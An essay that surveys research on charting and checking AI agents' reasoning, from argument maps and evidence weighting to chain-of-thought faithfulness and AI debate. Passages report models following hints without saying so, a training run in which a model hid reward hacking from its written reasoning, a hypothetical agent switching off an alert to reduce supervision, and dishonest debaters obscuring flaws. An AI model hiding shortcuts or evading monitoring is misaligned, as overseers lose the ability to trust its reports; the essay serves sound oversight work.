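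The English case of Edith Thompson, whose younger lover killed her husband, illustrates the method. The evidence is that the two wrote to each other and went out together without the husband's knowledge. The intermediate fact is that she incited the murder, and one generalization linking the evidence to that fact is that "older women tend to dominate". Few people would accept that as a reason to convict anyone once they saw it written down. A model that reliably made such beliefs explicit would do one of the most useful parts of charting.

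The models were much worse at deciding which evidence supports which fact. The best system was an agent that used GPT-4o mini and could look up legal definitions and review its own output. It found 41% of the evidence in the reference charts, but only 10% of the evidence it proposed was correct. An average test case had 39 pieces of evidence. If each piece supports one fact, the agent would propose about 150 links, of which about 16 would be right. An engineer might as well draw the chart from scratch as find and delete the wrong links. Shen and colleagues observed that all the models tended to attach evidence to a fact whether or not the fact followed from it.

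These models were from 2024, and today's would probably do better. People also often disagree about links, so the reference charts aren't the only reasonable ones. Still, the result suggests that a chart with many arrows may contain little support.

Other work on legal texts is less ambitious. *Making Judicial Reasoning Visible* (Chih, 2025) trained a model to recognize three parts of the reasoning in Taiwanese criminal judgments, including the assessment of evidence, and the model was about 70% accurate. It could help someone find the passages to chart, but it doesn't connect them. Apparently no one has published a test in which a model builds a Bayesian network from the documents in a legal case.

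### Linking each step to its premises

A reasoning chain is easier to chart than a case file because its steps are already written out. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) link each step to its premises, which they define as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it.

In their method, a model first lists the premises of each step in the chain. It then checks each step's arithmetic and whether the step follows from its premises, without looking at the rest of the chain. Finally, a program follows the links between steps and marks every step that is sound in itself but relies on a wrong one. The researchers call this an accumulation error. If step 3 wrongly puts the number of apples in a box at 12 and step 7 correctly doubles 12 to get 24, step 3 contains the mistake, but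 step 7 needs recalculating too.

Finding the premises was the easier part. Llama 3.1 70B found 97% of the premises in solutions to competition mathematics problems, though about 30% of those it listed were unnecessary. An extra premise does little harm, but a missing one can make a sound step look unfounded. Asking about each pair of steps separately gave worse results overall and would take a lot of computation for long chains.

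Checking each step against only its premises made GPT-4o better at finding errors in the competition problems:

| Type of solution | Steps classified correctly, whole chain shown | Steps classified correctly, premises only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with the model's own mistakes | 51% | 70% |
| Wrong, with planted mistakes | 68% | 77% |
| Right | 99% | 92% |

Models that see the whole chain tend to call steps correct, and the new method's shorter context reduces this bias. The improvement was especially large for accumulation errors. In wrong solutions to school-level problems, Llama 3.1 70B identified 12% of these errors when it saw the whole chain and 58% with the new method.

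The new method also raises more false alarms. At the rates in the table, a sound chain of 100 steps would get about eight instead of one or two. The smallest Llama model did worse overall on the competition problems with the new method than without it, so a weak checker may not benefit.

In the first two rows, planted mistakes were easier to find than a model's own, even though GPT-4o had adjusted the later steps to fit the planted ones. Nobody has yet run the experiment on charting, but if it plants errors in agent runs, it may overstate how many real errors auditors would catch.

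Mathematics suits this method because everything a step needs is in the problem or in earlier steps. The agent's conclusion about the outage, however, also relies on a log, two reports and an unstated belief about coincidences. Using the method there would require allowing outside records and generalizations as premises, which would make it similar to a Wigmore chart.

### Adding up support and objections

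Premise links show what a conclusion depends on, but not how strong that conclusion is. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024), a model writes one argument for a claim and one against it. In a larger version, it also writes an argument for and against each of those. The model gives every argument a base score between 0 and 1 according to how convincing it seems, and a fixed formula combines the arguments.

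If the arguments that support a claim have strengths v₁ to vₙ, their combined strength is

s = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ).

The same formula gives the combined strength a of the objections. If the claim has a base score of b, its final strength is

b + (1 − b)(s − a) if the support is stronger, or

b − b(a − s) if the objections are stronger.

The program starts with the lowest arguments and works up to the claim, which it calls true if the final strength is above 0.5.

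Suppose the claim that the configuration change caused the outage has a base score of 0.5. A monitoring report that checkouts failed three minutes after the change supports the claim with a strength of 0.6, and the objection that nobody knows what the change did has a strength of 0.4. The claim's score is then 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 0.60. If the model adds the second monitoring report as another argument of strength 0.6 for the claim, the combined support s rises to 0.84 and the claim's score to 0.72. Five such reports would raise the score to 0.79, even if they all copied the same sensor.

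The formula can't detect that the reports share a source, so the model has to show this in the map, for example by putting both reports under a single argument about the sensor reading. If that argument also has a base score of 0.6, the second report adds about 5 percentage points to the claim instead of 12. The arithmetic is always correct, but if the model draws the map badly, the result still counts the same evidence twice. The scores also aren't probabilities, so checking them against how often such claims turn out to be true would take further work.

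On three sets of true-or-false claims, this method was about as accurate as asking the model directly or having it write a reasoning chain. With GPT-4o on medical claims, the simpler version of the method got 83% right, compared with 85% for either alternative. In that test, the model also chose the claim's base score. When the researchers fixed that score at 0.5, so that the answer depended only on the arguments, accuracy fell to 74%. Some of the method's accuracy therefore comes from the model's initial confidence in the claim, which the map doesn't explain.

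The method does have an advantage over an ordinary reasoning chain, because the final answer is calculated from the arguments and their scores. A reader who disagrees with an argument can change its score and see the effect. In one example, an objection with a score of 0.9 led to the wrong answer. The objection's reasoning was faulty, and lowering its score to 0.5 produced the right answer. Freedman and colleagues prove that raising the score of an argument for a claim can never lower the result. They had not yet tested whether people make good corrections.

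### Glassbox

Nowak, Bickov and colleagues (2026), in *Glassbox*, put several of these ideas into a chat program. When a user asks a question, the program picks one of four kinds of argument map, or none, and gives its reason:

| Kind of map | What it contains | Does the program calculate strengths? |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional | Formulas linked by named rules of inference | No |
| Toulmin | A claim, its grounds, a warrant that connects them, backing for the warrant, and a rebuttal | No |
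| Support and objection | Arguments with confidence scores, combined by the formula above | Yes |
| Bayesian | Prior probabilities and the conclusions that follow from them | Yes |

The Toulmin map, named after the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, is the most similar to a Wigmore chart because its warrant serves the same purpose as a generalization.

Once the model drafts a map, the program pauses the answer and sends the map to a panel of AI judges. Each votes to pass or fail it on syntax, validity, readability, completeness, how well calibrated its numbers are, and whether it contrasts the answer with alternatives. A map needs a majority to pass. If it fails, the model repairs it using the judges' comments, and the panel votes again. The medium setting uses three judges and allows at most two repairs. If the map still fails after the last repair, the program shows it anyway, along with the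 votes.

In the researchers' demonstration, a user asks whether to accept a fourth request this month to review a paper. Two of the three judges reject the first map because its two supporting arguments aren't connected to the claim that the user should accept the request. In the repaired map, that claim has a strength of 40%. The user thinks the model has underestimated how much time is available and raises the score of the argument about time from 0.60 to 0.90. The program immediately recalculates the claim's strength as 52%. The user then submits the change with a note, and the model must either adopt the change or defend its original map. The model adopts the change and drops an objection that the note has answered, which raises the claim's strength to 63%.

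This works well when the user knows something the model doesn't, such as their own schedule. An engineer who already believes the agent's explanation could use the same controls to raise its score, so the program should record each edit and the reason for it.

To find out whether drawing maps makes answers worse, Nowak and colleagues compared them with ordinary reasoning chains:

| Model and test | Ordinary chain | Lowest and highest of the four maps | Program picks the map |
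|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, everyday situations | 90.0% | 86.5% to 91.4% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, expert-level exam questions | 20.2% | 16.2% to 20.6% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, questions with unstated steps | 84.6% | 79.5% to 85.5% | 83.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, everyday situations | 85.8% | 85.8% to 86.2% | 86.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, expert-level exam questions | 25.6% | 25.6% to 28.6% | 26.3% |
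| Claude Haiku 5.5, questions with unstated steps | 84.6% | 82.8% to 84.3% | 83.6% |

The tests showed no systematic loss of accuracy. The largest drops, about five points, occurred with two kinds of map on questions with unstated steps, the questions most like multi-hop reasoning. Letting the program pick the map avoided most of that loss.

The researchers turned the judges off for this comparison, so it doesn't show whether the panel and the repairs improve anything. They also say they haven't yet compared the judges with human raters. Repeated attempts could also weaken the panel. If each judge catches 70% of faulty maps and the judges make unrelated mistakes, a majority of three catches about 78%. But if the model submits three faulty versions, and each panel vote is independent of the last, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.78³, or about 52%. A user should therefore check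 how many attempts a map needed, which the program displays.

### Do models weigh evidence soundly?

A model that scores arguments or fills in a network's tables also has to judge how much each piece of evidence counts. Zhang, Jiang and Lu tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios with conflicting reports in *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026). In one test, one source had been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four of eight. They then swapped the two records and changed nothing else. They measured how often the model identified the source with the better record, and separately how much the swap changed its choice between the two accounts.

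Zhang and colleagues don't treat either choice as the right one. But if the records are a fair guide and nothing else favours either account, the account from the source with the better record is seven times as likely as the other. Someone following Bayes' rule would switch sides whenever the records were swapped, so how often they chose a given account would change by 100 percentage points.

In another test, they added support for one account in three steps. They repeated a report, then had a second messenger pass on the same observation, and then replaced that with a separate observation. The messengers never made copying mistakes, so only the last step added evidence. The table shows results for five of the models on the most tightly controlled scenarios, with changes in percentage points:

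| Model | Identified the better source | Swapping the records | Repeating a report | Second messenger, same observation | Separate observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | −23 | −1 | +42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | +3 | +1 | +75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 | +17 | +10 | +27 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | −3 | +7 | +35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 | −7 | +8 | +20 |

All five models could identify which source had the better record, but this never affected Qwen3.8-27B's choice. GPT-5.4 handled dependent reports almost perfectly but gave almost no weight to the sources' records, while GPT-6 Sol followed the records every time. The two steps that added no evidence moved Claude Opus 4.7's choices by 27 points in total, as much as the separate observation did. It would be risky to let that model decide how much a second monitoring report adds.

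A model that does well on one test may not do well on another. GPT-6 Sol distinguished shared from separate observations in this test, but the distinction made a difference of less than one point in another set of scenarios from the same study.

The researchers also tried to improve how three Qwen models used evidence. They first restated the relevant facts in prose, then arranged the same facts in a chart-like ledger by source and by how the evidence was related, and then added a general rule for weighing evidence. For Qwen3.5-27B, swapping the records changed 1% of choices at first, 26% after the restatement, 25% with the ledger and 64% with the rule. But the ledger made both larger models about ten points more sensitive to whether two reports came from separate observations. This suggests that a chart can help a model notice shared sources, but the model may need explicit instructions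 to use what it knows about their reliability.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied how models respond when a user or a tool suggests an answer. They ran more than ten million trials with 12 models that anyone can download. Before making a suggestion, they measured how probable the model considered each possible answer. They describe the effect as

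log of final odds = w × log of initial odds + push from the suggestion.

Under Bayes' rule, w, the weight on a model's prior odds, is 1. On arithmetic problems it was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models tested, so they gave their prior odds too little weight. If w is 0.4, prior odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a model's answer count as only 2.4 to 1, even before the suggestion's own effect is included.

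The models largely ignored an exact repeat of a suggestion. A second, distinct message that agreed with the first had less effect than the first, although independent sources should each count in full. Later messages also carried more weight than earlier ones, so changing the order of the evidence could change the result. Order wouldn't matter in a Bayesian network, which is a good reason to let software combine the evidence even if a model supplies the numbers.

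More surprisingly, models adopted solutions that they had already rejected as faulty. Kawada and Kellis gave models sets of logical constraints and proposed solutions that violated some of them. When asked only to check the solutions, and allowed to show their working, most models rejected at least 90% of the faulty ones. But when they had to solve the problems themselves and saw the same faulty solutions as suggestions, they adopted 93% to 100% of those they had rejected. Qwen3-32B adopted every faulty solution, having rejected all of them when checking.

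The models usually wrote very little before answering in these trials. Gemma 4 31B wrote more on some scientific problems, and the longer it worked on them, the fewer wrong suggestions it adopted. More capable models that reason at length may therefore do better. Even so, having software act on a checker's verdict is safer than showing the verdict to the model and hoping it responds. Mukherjee and colleagues' program does this by marking every step that relies on a wrong one.

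### When a model charts its own reasoning

The main objection to automatic charting is that it may be circular. If the agent that investigated the outage wrongly treated the two monitoring reports as independent, it will probably draw them as two separate lines of support. The engineer then sees the same mistake again, in a form that looks as if someone had checked it. Glassbox is open to this objection because the same model writes the answer, the map and the repairs.

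Kawada and Kellis provide indirect evidence that the worry is justified. They found that models are poor at detecting the errors they are most likely to make. For each arithmetic problem, they identified a model's most common wrong answer, then suggested to the model either that answer or a comparable wrong one. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own typical mistake 65% of the time and the other wrong answers 6% of the time. All nine models accepted their own mistakes more often, though the gap was not always so large.

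The same result supports the first reply, which is to use a different model as the checker. A checker that doesn't share the first model's typical mistakes should be less likely to accept them. In the Glassbox demonstration, the three judges came from three different companies, and *MArgE* (2025) combines arguments from several models to decide whether a claim is true. But a different model isn't always a good checker. Two large Llama models accepted about two thirds of wrong answers that weren't their typical mistakes. Models from different companies may also share errors, for example because they learned from similar texts.

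The second model should also draw its own chart from the original records before it sees the agent's chart. If it only reviews the agent's chart, it may accept the suggested links, just as the models in these experiments accepted suggested answers. A program could then compare the two charts and show the engineer where they differ.

Another reply is that people can check a sample. Mukherjee and colleagues used OpenAI's o1-preview to produce the reference labels for their study, and two of them reviewed 71 samples. They disagreed with four of its judgements about premises and five about errors. Because the sample was small, the true rate of disagreement about premises could be anywhere from about 2% to 14%. Spot checks can show whether a charting system is generally reliable, but they could easily miss one bad link.

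For a single important decision, the engineer should choose which links to check instead of sampling them at random. Freedman and colleagues suggest directing people to the arguments with the greatest influence on the result. A program can find these by removing each argument in turn and recalculating the result. In the outage case, the sensor reading would rank near the top if the chart shows that both reports depend on it.

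The strongest reply is to check the chart against its sources, which relies less on any model's judgement. Software can confirm that the deployment log has an entry for 14:02 and that both reports give 14:05. It can also trace the reports' records back to the sensor, if the monitoring system stores each reading's source. *AI-Assisted Evidence and the Dossier Space Experiment* (Tombs, 2026) proposes similar safeguards for lawyers. The proposed system would keep the original documents intact, give each a digital fingerprint, and link every claim to the material behind it. Tombs has not yet reported any results.

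Checking sources can also remove the need to weigh conflicting reports. When Zhang and colleagues added a trusted record that settled the disputed fact, all five models in the table above answered correctly at least 96% of the time, even though they weigh evidence very differently. If the servers' own error logs record when checkouts began to fail, the engineer doesn't need a model to estimate how much evidence a second copy of the sensor reading adds.

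## Errors that a well-formed chart can miss

A chart can mislead an engineer even if every record she checks exists and every arrow she checks makes sense. The agent may have reached its answer for a reason it never wrote down. It may have left out a record that would have changed her mind. Or the argument may be too large for her to check in full, and one of the steps she didn't check may be wrong.

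### Reasoning that did not produce the answer

Nobody can tell from the text alone whether a chain is faithful, so researchers usually change something and see what happens to the answer. The best-known test adds a hint to the prompt. For example, a model might answer B to a multiple-choice question but switch to C when the prompt mentions that a professor favours C. If the new chain argues for C from the facts of the question and never mentions the professor, it is unfaithful, but a chart of it would look normal. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), separate teams found in 2023 and 2025 that models frequently follow hints without mentioning them.

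Other tests interfere with the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists the first four in this table, and *Lie to Me* (2026) describes the last:

| What researchers do | Sign that the reasoning may not matter |
|---|---|
| Ask for the answer without any reasoning | The answer is the same |
| Insert a mistake into the reasoning | The answer does not change |
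| Replace the reasoning with meaningless text | The answer does not change |
| Reword the reasoning but keep its meaning | The answer changes, so something other than the meaning mattered |
| Make the model unlearn one of the steps | The answer does not change |

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives a more exact definition. Whatever in the prompt affects the answer should do so through the chain. The chain should be sufficient, so that knowing it reduces uncertainty about the answer. It should be necessary, so that changing it changes the answer. And it should be complete, so that the prompt has no further influence once the chain is known:

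P(answer | chain and prompt) = P(answer | chain).

The chain of reasoning for C is sufficient, because a reader can predict the answer from it, but it is incomplete, because it omits the professor's opinion, which also affected the answer.

None of these tests is conclusive. A model that notices an inserted mistake and corrects it will keep its answer, and so look unfaithful, even though it read its reasoning carefully. The result also depends on which classifier researchers use to score the chains, as *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) warns.

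*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study of 12 openly available models in which faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on training method than on model size. Another study it cites found that rewarding models only for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without changing accuracy. A third found that steps stopped influencing the answer 70% to 85% of the way through the chain. An engineer who charts the reasoning by working down from the answer starts with these closing steps, which the model may have written after settling on its conclusion.

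Two studies from 2025 suggest that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. An agent can't know when checkouts failed without looking it up, so the steps in which it collects records probably affect its conclusion. But it may not need written reasoning to choose between two explanations of those records.

Training can also make reasoning less complete. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly. During the run, terms related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions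 rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the change.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning could have thought the model was improving. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the run to illustrate why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. One small run can't show how often current models hide shortcuts. The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so its reasoning remained worth reading.

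### When the stated case is enough

Nowak and colleagues acknowledge that a map in Glassbox shows a model's stated reasoning, not its internal computation. The same is true of a Wigmore chart of an AI agent's reasoning. But a checker often doesn't need to know what produced an answer, and a chart can still test whether the stated case supports the conclusion.

If every line of a proof follows from earlier ones, the theorem is true, regardless of how the mathematician arrived at it. She may have guessed it from a picture and found the proof months later.

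A well-formed chart can also be enough for a report whose sources the checker can open. Perhaps the agent blamed the configuration change only because a colleague's message suggested it. The engineer can still accept the conclusion if the servers' logs show the failures starting just after the change, and repeating the change on a test system breaks the checkout again.

A report needs more care than a proof, however, because it is a selection from a larger record, and an agent that settles on an answer first may select whatever supports it. Suppose an agent makes a convincing case for 90% of its correct conclusions. If it follows the evidence, it might do so for only 20% of its wrong ones, and a convincing case would have a likelihood ratio of 4.5. If it argues for an answer it has already chosen, it might do so for 75% of its wrong ones, and the ratio would be only 1.2. The engineer would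 then learn almost nothing from how convincing the case is and would have to rely on the records.

The agent's stated case is not enough to establish its motives. If the agent switched off an alert during the repair and wrote that the alert was sending duplicate messages, a chart can show that there were duplicates and that switching off the alert was reasonable, but not that the duplicates were the agent's actual reason. The company needs to know the actual reason because an agent that wanted less supervision might also switch off alerts that work well.

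The engineer could draw another chart, with "The agent switched off the alert because of the duplicates" as the ultimate probandum. On that chart, the agent's explanation is testimony, and it relies on the generalization that an agent's stated reasons are usually its real ones. The faithfulness studies test roughly that generalization, and their results don't justify much confidence in it. The agent's behavior in other situations is better evidence. *Position* (2026) describes a test that changes the factor the agent called decisive in its reasoning. If the agent also switches off the alert when there are no duplicates, its explanation was false or incomplete.

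### Evidence left off the chart

Sally Clark's lawyers could not have charted laboratory results that the pathologist left out of his reports. But people also miss gaps they could have noticed in the argument itself.

The research organization Ought (2020) studied this with film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and made a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations that counted against it. Judges who had not read the review saw one step of the argument at a time and estimated how likely it was to be valid. Under one way of combining their estimates, nine false claims passed. In eight of these, the judges had not noticed that key evidence was missing.

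One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasized the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. But the excitement was about the film's artistic treatment of history. No subclaim connected the excitement to the politics, and the judges didn't notice. The second expert couldn't point out the gap because the rules allowed only quotations, and a missing connection can't be quoted. Ought suggested letting critics state objections in their own words. A Wigmore chart already allows this, so an engineer could add "Nothing here shows what the changed setting does" as a separate objection.

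A quotation can also mislead when the evidence against the claim it supports is spread over a whole document. Another false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The review called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the claim, and only scattered details revealed that they were adults. Ought describes a typical case in which the quotation alone makes a claim more than 60% likely, but the full review makes it less than 10% likely. A checker who opens a source only to confirm that a quotation is accurate will miss this kind of error.

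The engineer can use a rival hypothesis, like an objection on a Wigmore chart, to decide what to look for. Experiments in which people hear both sides have had mixed results. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), people with limited access to a passage did not answer questions about it more accurately after reading counter-arguments. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), AI models that could read a story argued for different answers over several rounds, and the judges, who could not read it, reached more truthful answers when the debaters were more persuasive. Unlike these judges, the engineer can open the records, so even a rival hypothesis she finds unconvincing can lead her to a document the agent ignored. *When does debate help a weak judge?* says a critic can help in a similar way, by narrowing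 a large task to one disputed part that is easier to check.

If the engineer searches the records herself before looking at the agent's chart, she can use the overlap between the two searches to estimate roughly how many relevant records both missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in the same way, by catching animals twice. Suppose the agent's chart cites 20 relevant records and the engineer finds 12, including 8 of the agent's. She found 40% of the agent's records. If she found the same share of all the relevant records, there are 12 / 0.4, or 30, of them. Together the two lists contain 24, so about six are still missing. The estimate is too low if she and the agent tend to overlook the same kinds of record, for example because both searched only the shop's own systems.

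Comparing the chart with the full record is a separate check, and which records the engineer needs depends on where the missing evidence is:

| Where the missing evidence is | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's run but not on the chart | The agent read the network switch's error log and never cited it | A list of everything the agent opened |
| In the company's files, but the agent never opened it | A notice from the payment company | An independent search, guided by rival hypotheses |
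| Nowhere yet | Nobody has compared the sensor's clock with another clock | Asking what each hypothesis predicts, then doing a new test |

Software can produce the list for the first row. The AI judges in Glassbox vote on whether a map is complete, but judges who see only the map can't know about evidence in any of these places.

The absence of an expected record can also be strong evidence. Suppose the servers had a 90% chance of logging an error that named the changed setting if the configuration change caused the outage, but only a 5% chance if something else did. If the engineer searches and finds no such error, the likelihood ratio is 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.11. After the sensor reading, the odds were 2 to 1 that the change was to blame, so the missing error lowers the probability from 67% to about 17%. If nobody has searched, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 67%. A chart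 therefore needs an entry such as "A search of the server logs found no error naming the setting", because a blank space could mean either that a search found nothing or that nobody searched.

### A flaw that no single step shows

Checking every step works only if the argument is small enough. Researchers hoped to remove this limit through debate, in which two AI models argue about an answer and break it into smaller and smaller claims, following only the disputed ones, until a person can judge what is left. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports tests of this idea with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

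In a small example, a quick test shows that the number 8,051 isn't prime but doesn't reveal what divides it. Someone who insists that it is prime could claim that no number from 2 to 30 divides it, that no number from 31 to 60 does, and that no number from 61 to 89 does. Together, these three claims would be a proof, because a number that isn't prime always has a factor between 2 and its square root. The first two claims are true, but the third is false because 8,051 is 83 × 97. A checker with a calculator can soon find the false claim.

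Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits whose factors nobody has published. If a debater divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that each contains no factor, exactly 999 of the claims are true. Both debaters know that one is false, because the quick test works on this number as well, but neither can say which. A judge who examines 30 of them at random has a 3% chance of picking the false one, and might be unable to recognize it. Each claim has a 99.9% chance of being true, yet the conclusion that the number has no factors is certainly false. In the Dutch robbery network, too, each table looked reasonable, but together they gave a result that the network's makers considered wrong.

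This example is artificial, because the honest side can show that the quick test is reliable. Barnes and Christiano found less obvious cases in debates about physics, where finding the flaw seemed to require checking every step. Honest arguments looked much the same. Two had around 30 steps each, with less than half of the argument written out, and judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side. Judges also could not identify the dishonest argument by asking whether it matched the debater's own thinking, because even an honest explanation may not match it. An expert who relies on intuition may have to construct a different argument for a layperson.

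Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge who checks only some of the steps can trust two kinds of argument: those small enough for the judge to find a single flaw, and those that fail only if they contain many flaws. They believe that many important decisions lack such an argument. Their evidence is a set of worked examples, which show that the problem occurs but not how often.

Ought's results suggest that even small arguments are difficult to judge one step at a time. Judges did no better than chance when they saw only the claim. When they saw the arguments, which averaged about four steps, the best settings led Ought to accept 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, so 69% of the decisions were correct. But Ought chose these settings after seeing the results, and with other settings as few as 55% were correct. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step. Ought accepted a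 claim whenever its weakest step passed, which is lenient because, as Cohen argued about civil claims, an argument can be probably wrong even when each of its steps is probably right.

### Putting probabilities on the subclaims

In the original form of debate, the honest side loses if it can't find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) remove this requirement in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI model, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. Another, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until the last round, when a person judges a small subclaim. The prover gains if it is right about the direction of the estimator's error and loses if it is wrong.

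Imagine a dishonest prover that splits the possible factors of RSA-2048 into ten ranges. The estimator knows that one of the ten subclaims is false but not which, so it gives each a probability of 90% and gives no chance to all ten being true. The prover doesn't know which is false either. Suppose it picks one, calls 90% too low, and a judge could settle the matter at once. The prover would gain 0.1 if the subclaim is true and lose 0.9 if it is false, so on average it would gain

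0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

An honest prover who knows that all ten of its subclaims are true would gain 0.1 every time. The estimator therefore only has to judge realistically where a flaw might be, not find it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win under two assumptions. The prover must be able to answer every subclaim in its argument correctly, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion may change with a probability of at most ρε, however the errors coincide. A small ρ means a stable argument:

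| Argument | ρ | Highest chance of a wrong conclusion if each part has a 1% chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the majority decides | 4 | 4% |
| Ten steps, all of which must be right | 10 | 10% |
| A thousand steps, all of which must be right | 1,000 | 100% |

The first row is an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong at the same time to overturn the majority.

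If the prover can find only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects it, even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake, because the protocol can't distinguish correct unstable arguments from false ones. But the protocol may reject many true answers that depend on long, delicate reasoning. For mathematics, they suggest having a computer check a formal proof instead.

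The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so a judge may still be wrong about a particular one. It assumes that training leads both models to play the game well, which may not happen with real language models. The estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so that number has to stay small.

A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability. An earlier forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, examined another weakness. The original version made arguments stable by taking a majority vote among independent pieces of evidence, but the protocol could not verify their independence. Sources that shared an error, like the two monitoring reports, could therefore have outvoted a sound one. The revised definition allows for errors that occur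 together.

An engineer can use the idea of stability without running a debate. Her chart of the outage is unstable because a single error in the sensor's clock would overturn the conclusion. She could look for two other sources of evidence on the timing, such as the servers' error logs and customers' complaints, and accept that the failures followed the change only if at least two of the three sources agree. No single error could then overturn the conclusion, as long as the sources don't share a clock. She can't use this method to stabilize a conclusion that needs every one of a thousand steps to be right. She would need software that can check every step, or else she should treat the conclusion as unproven.
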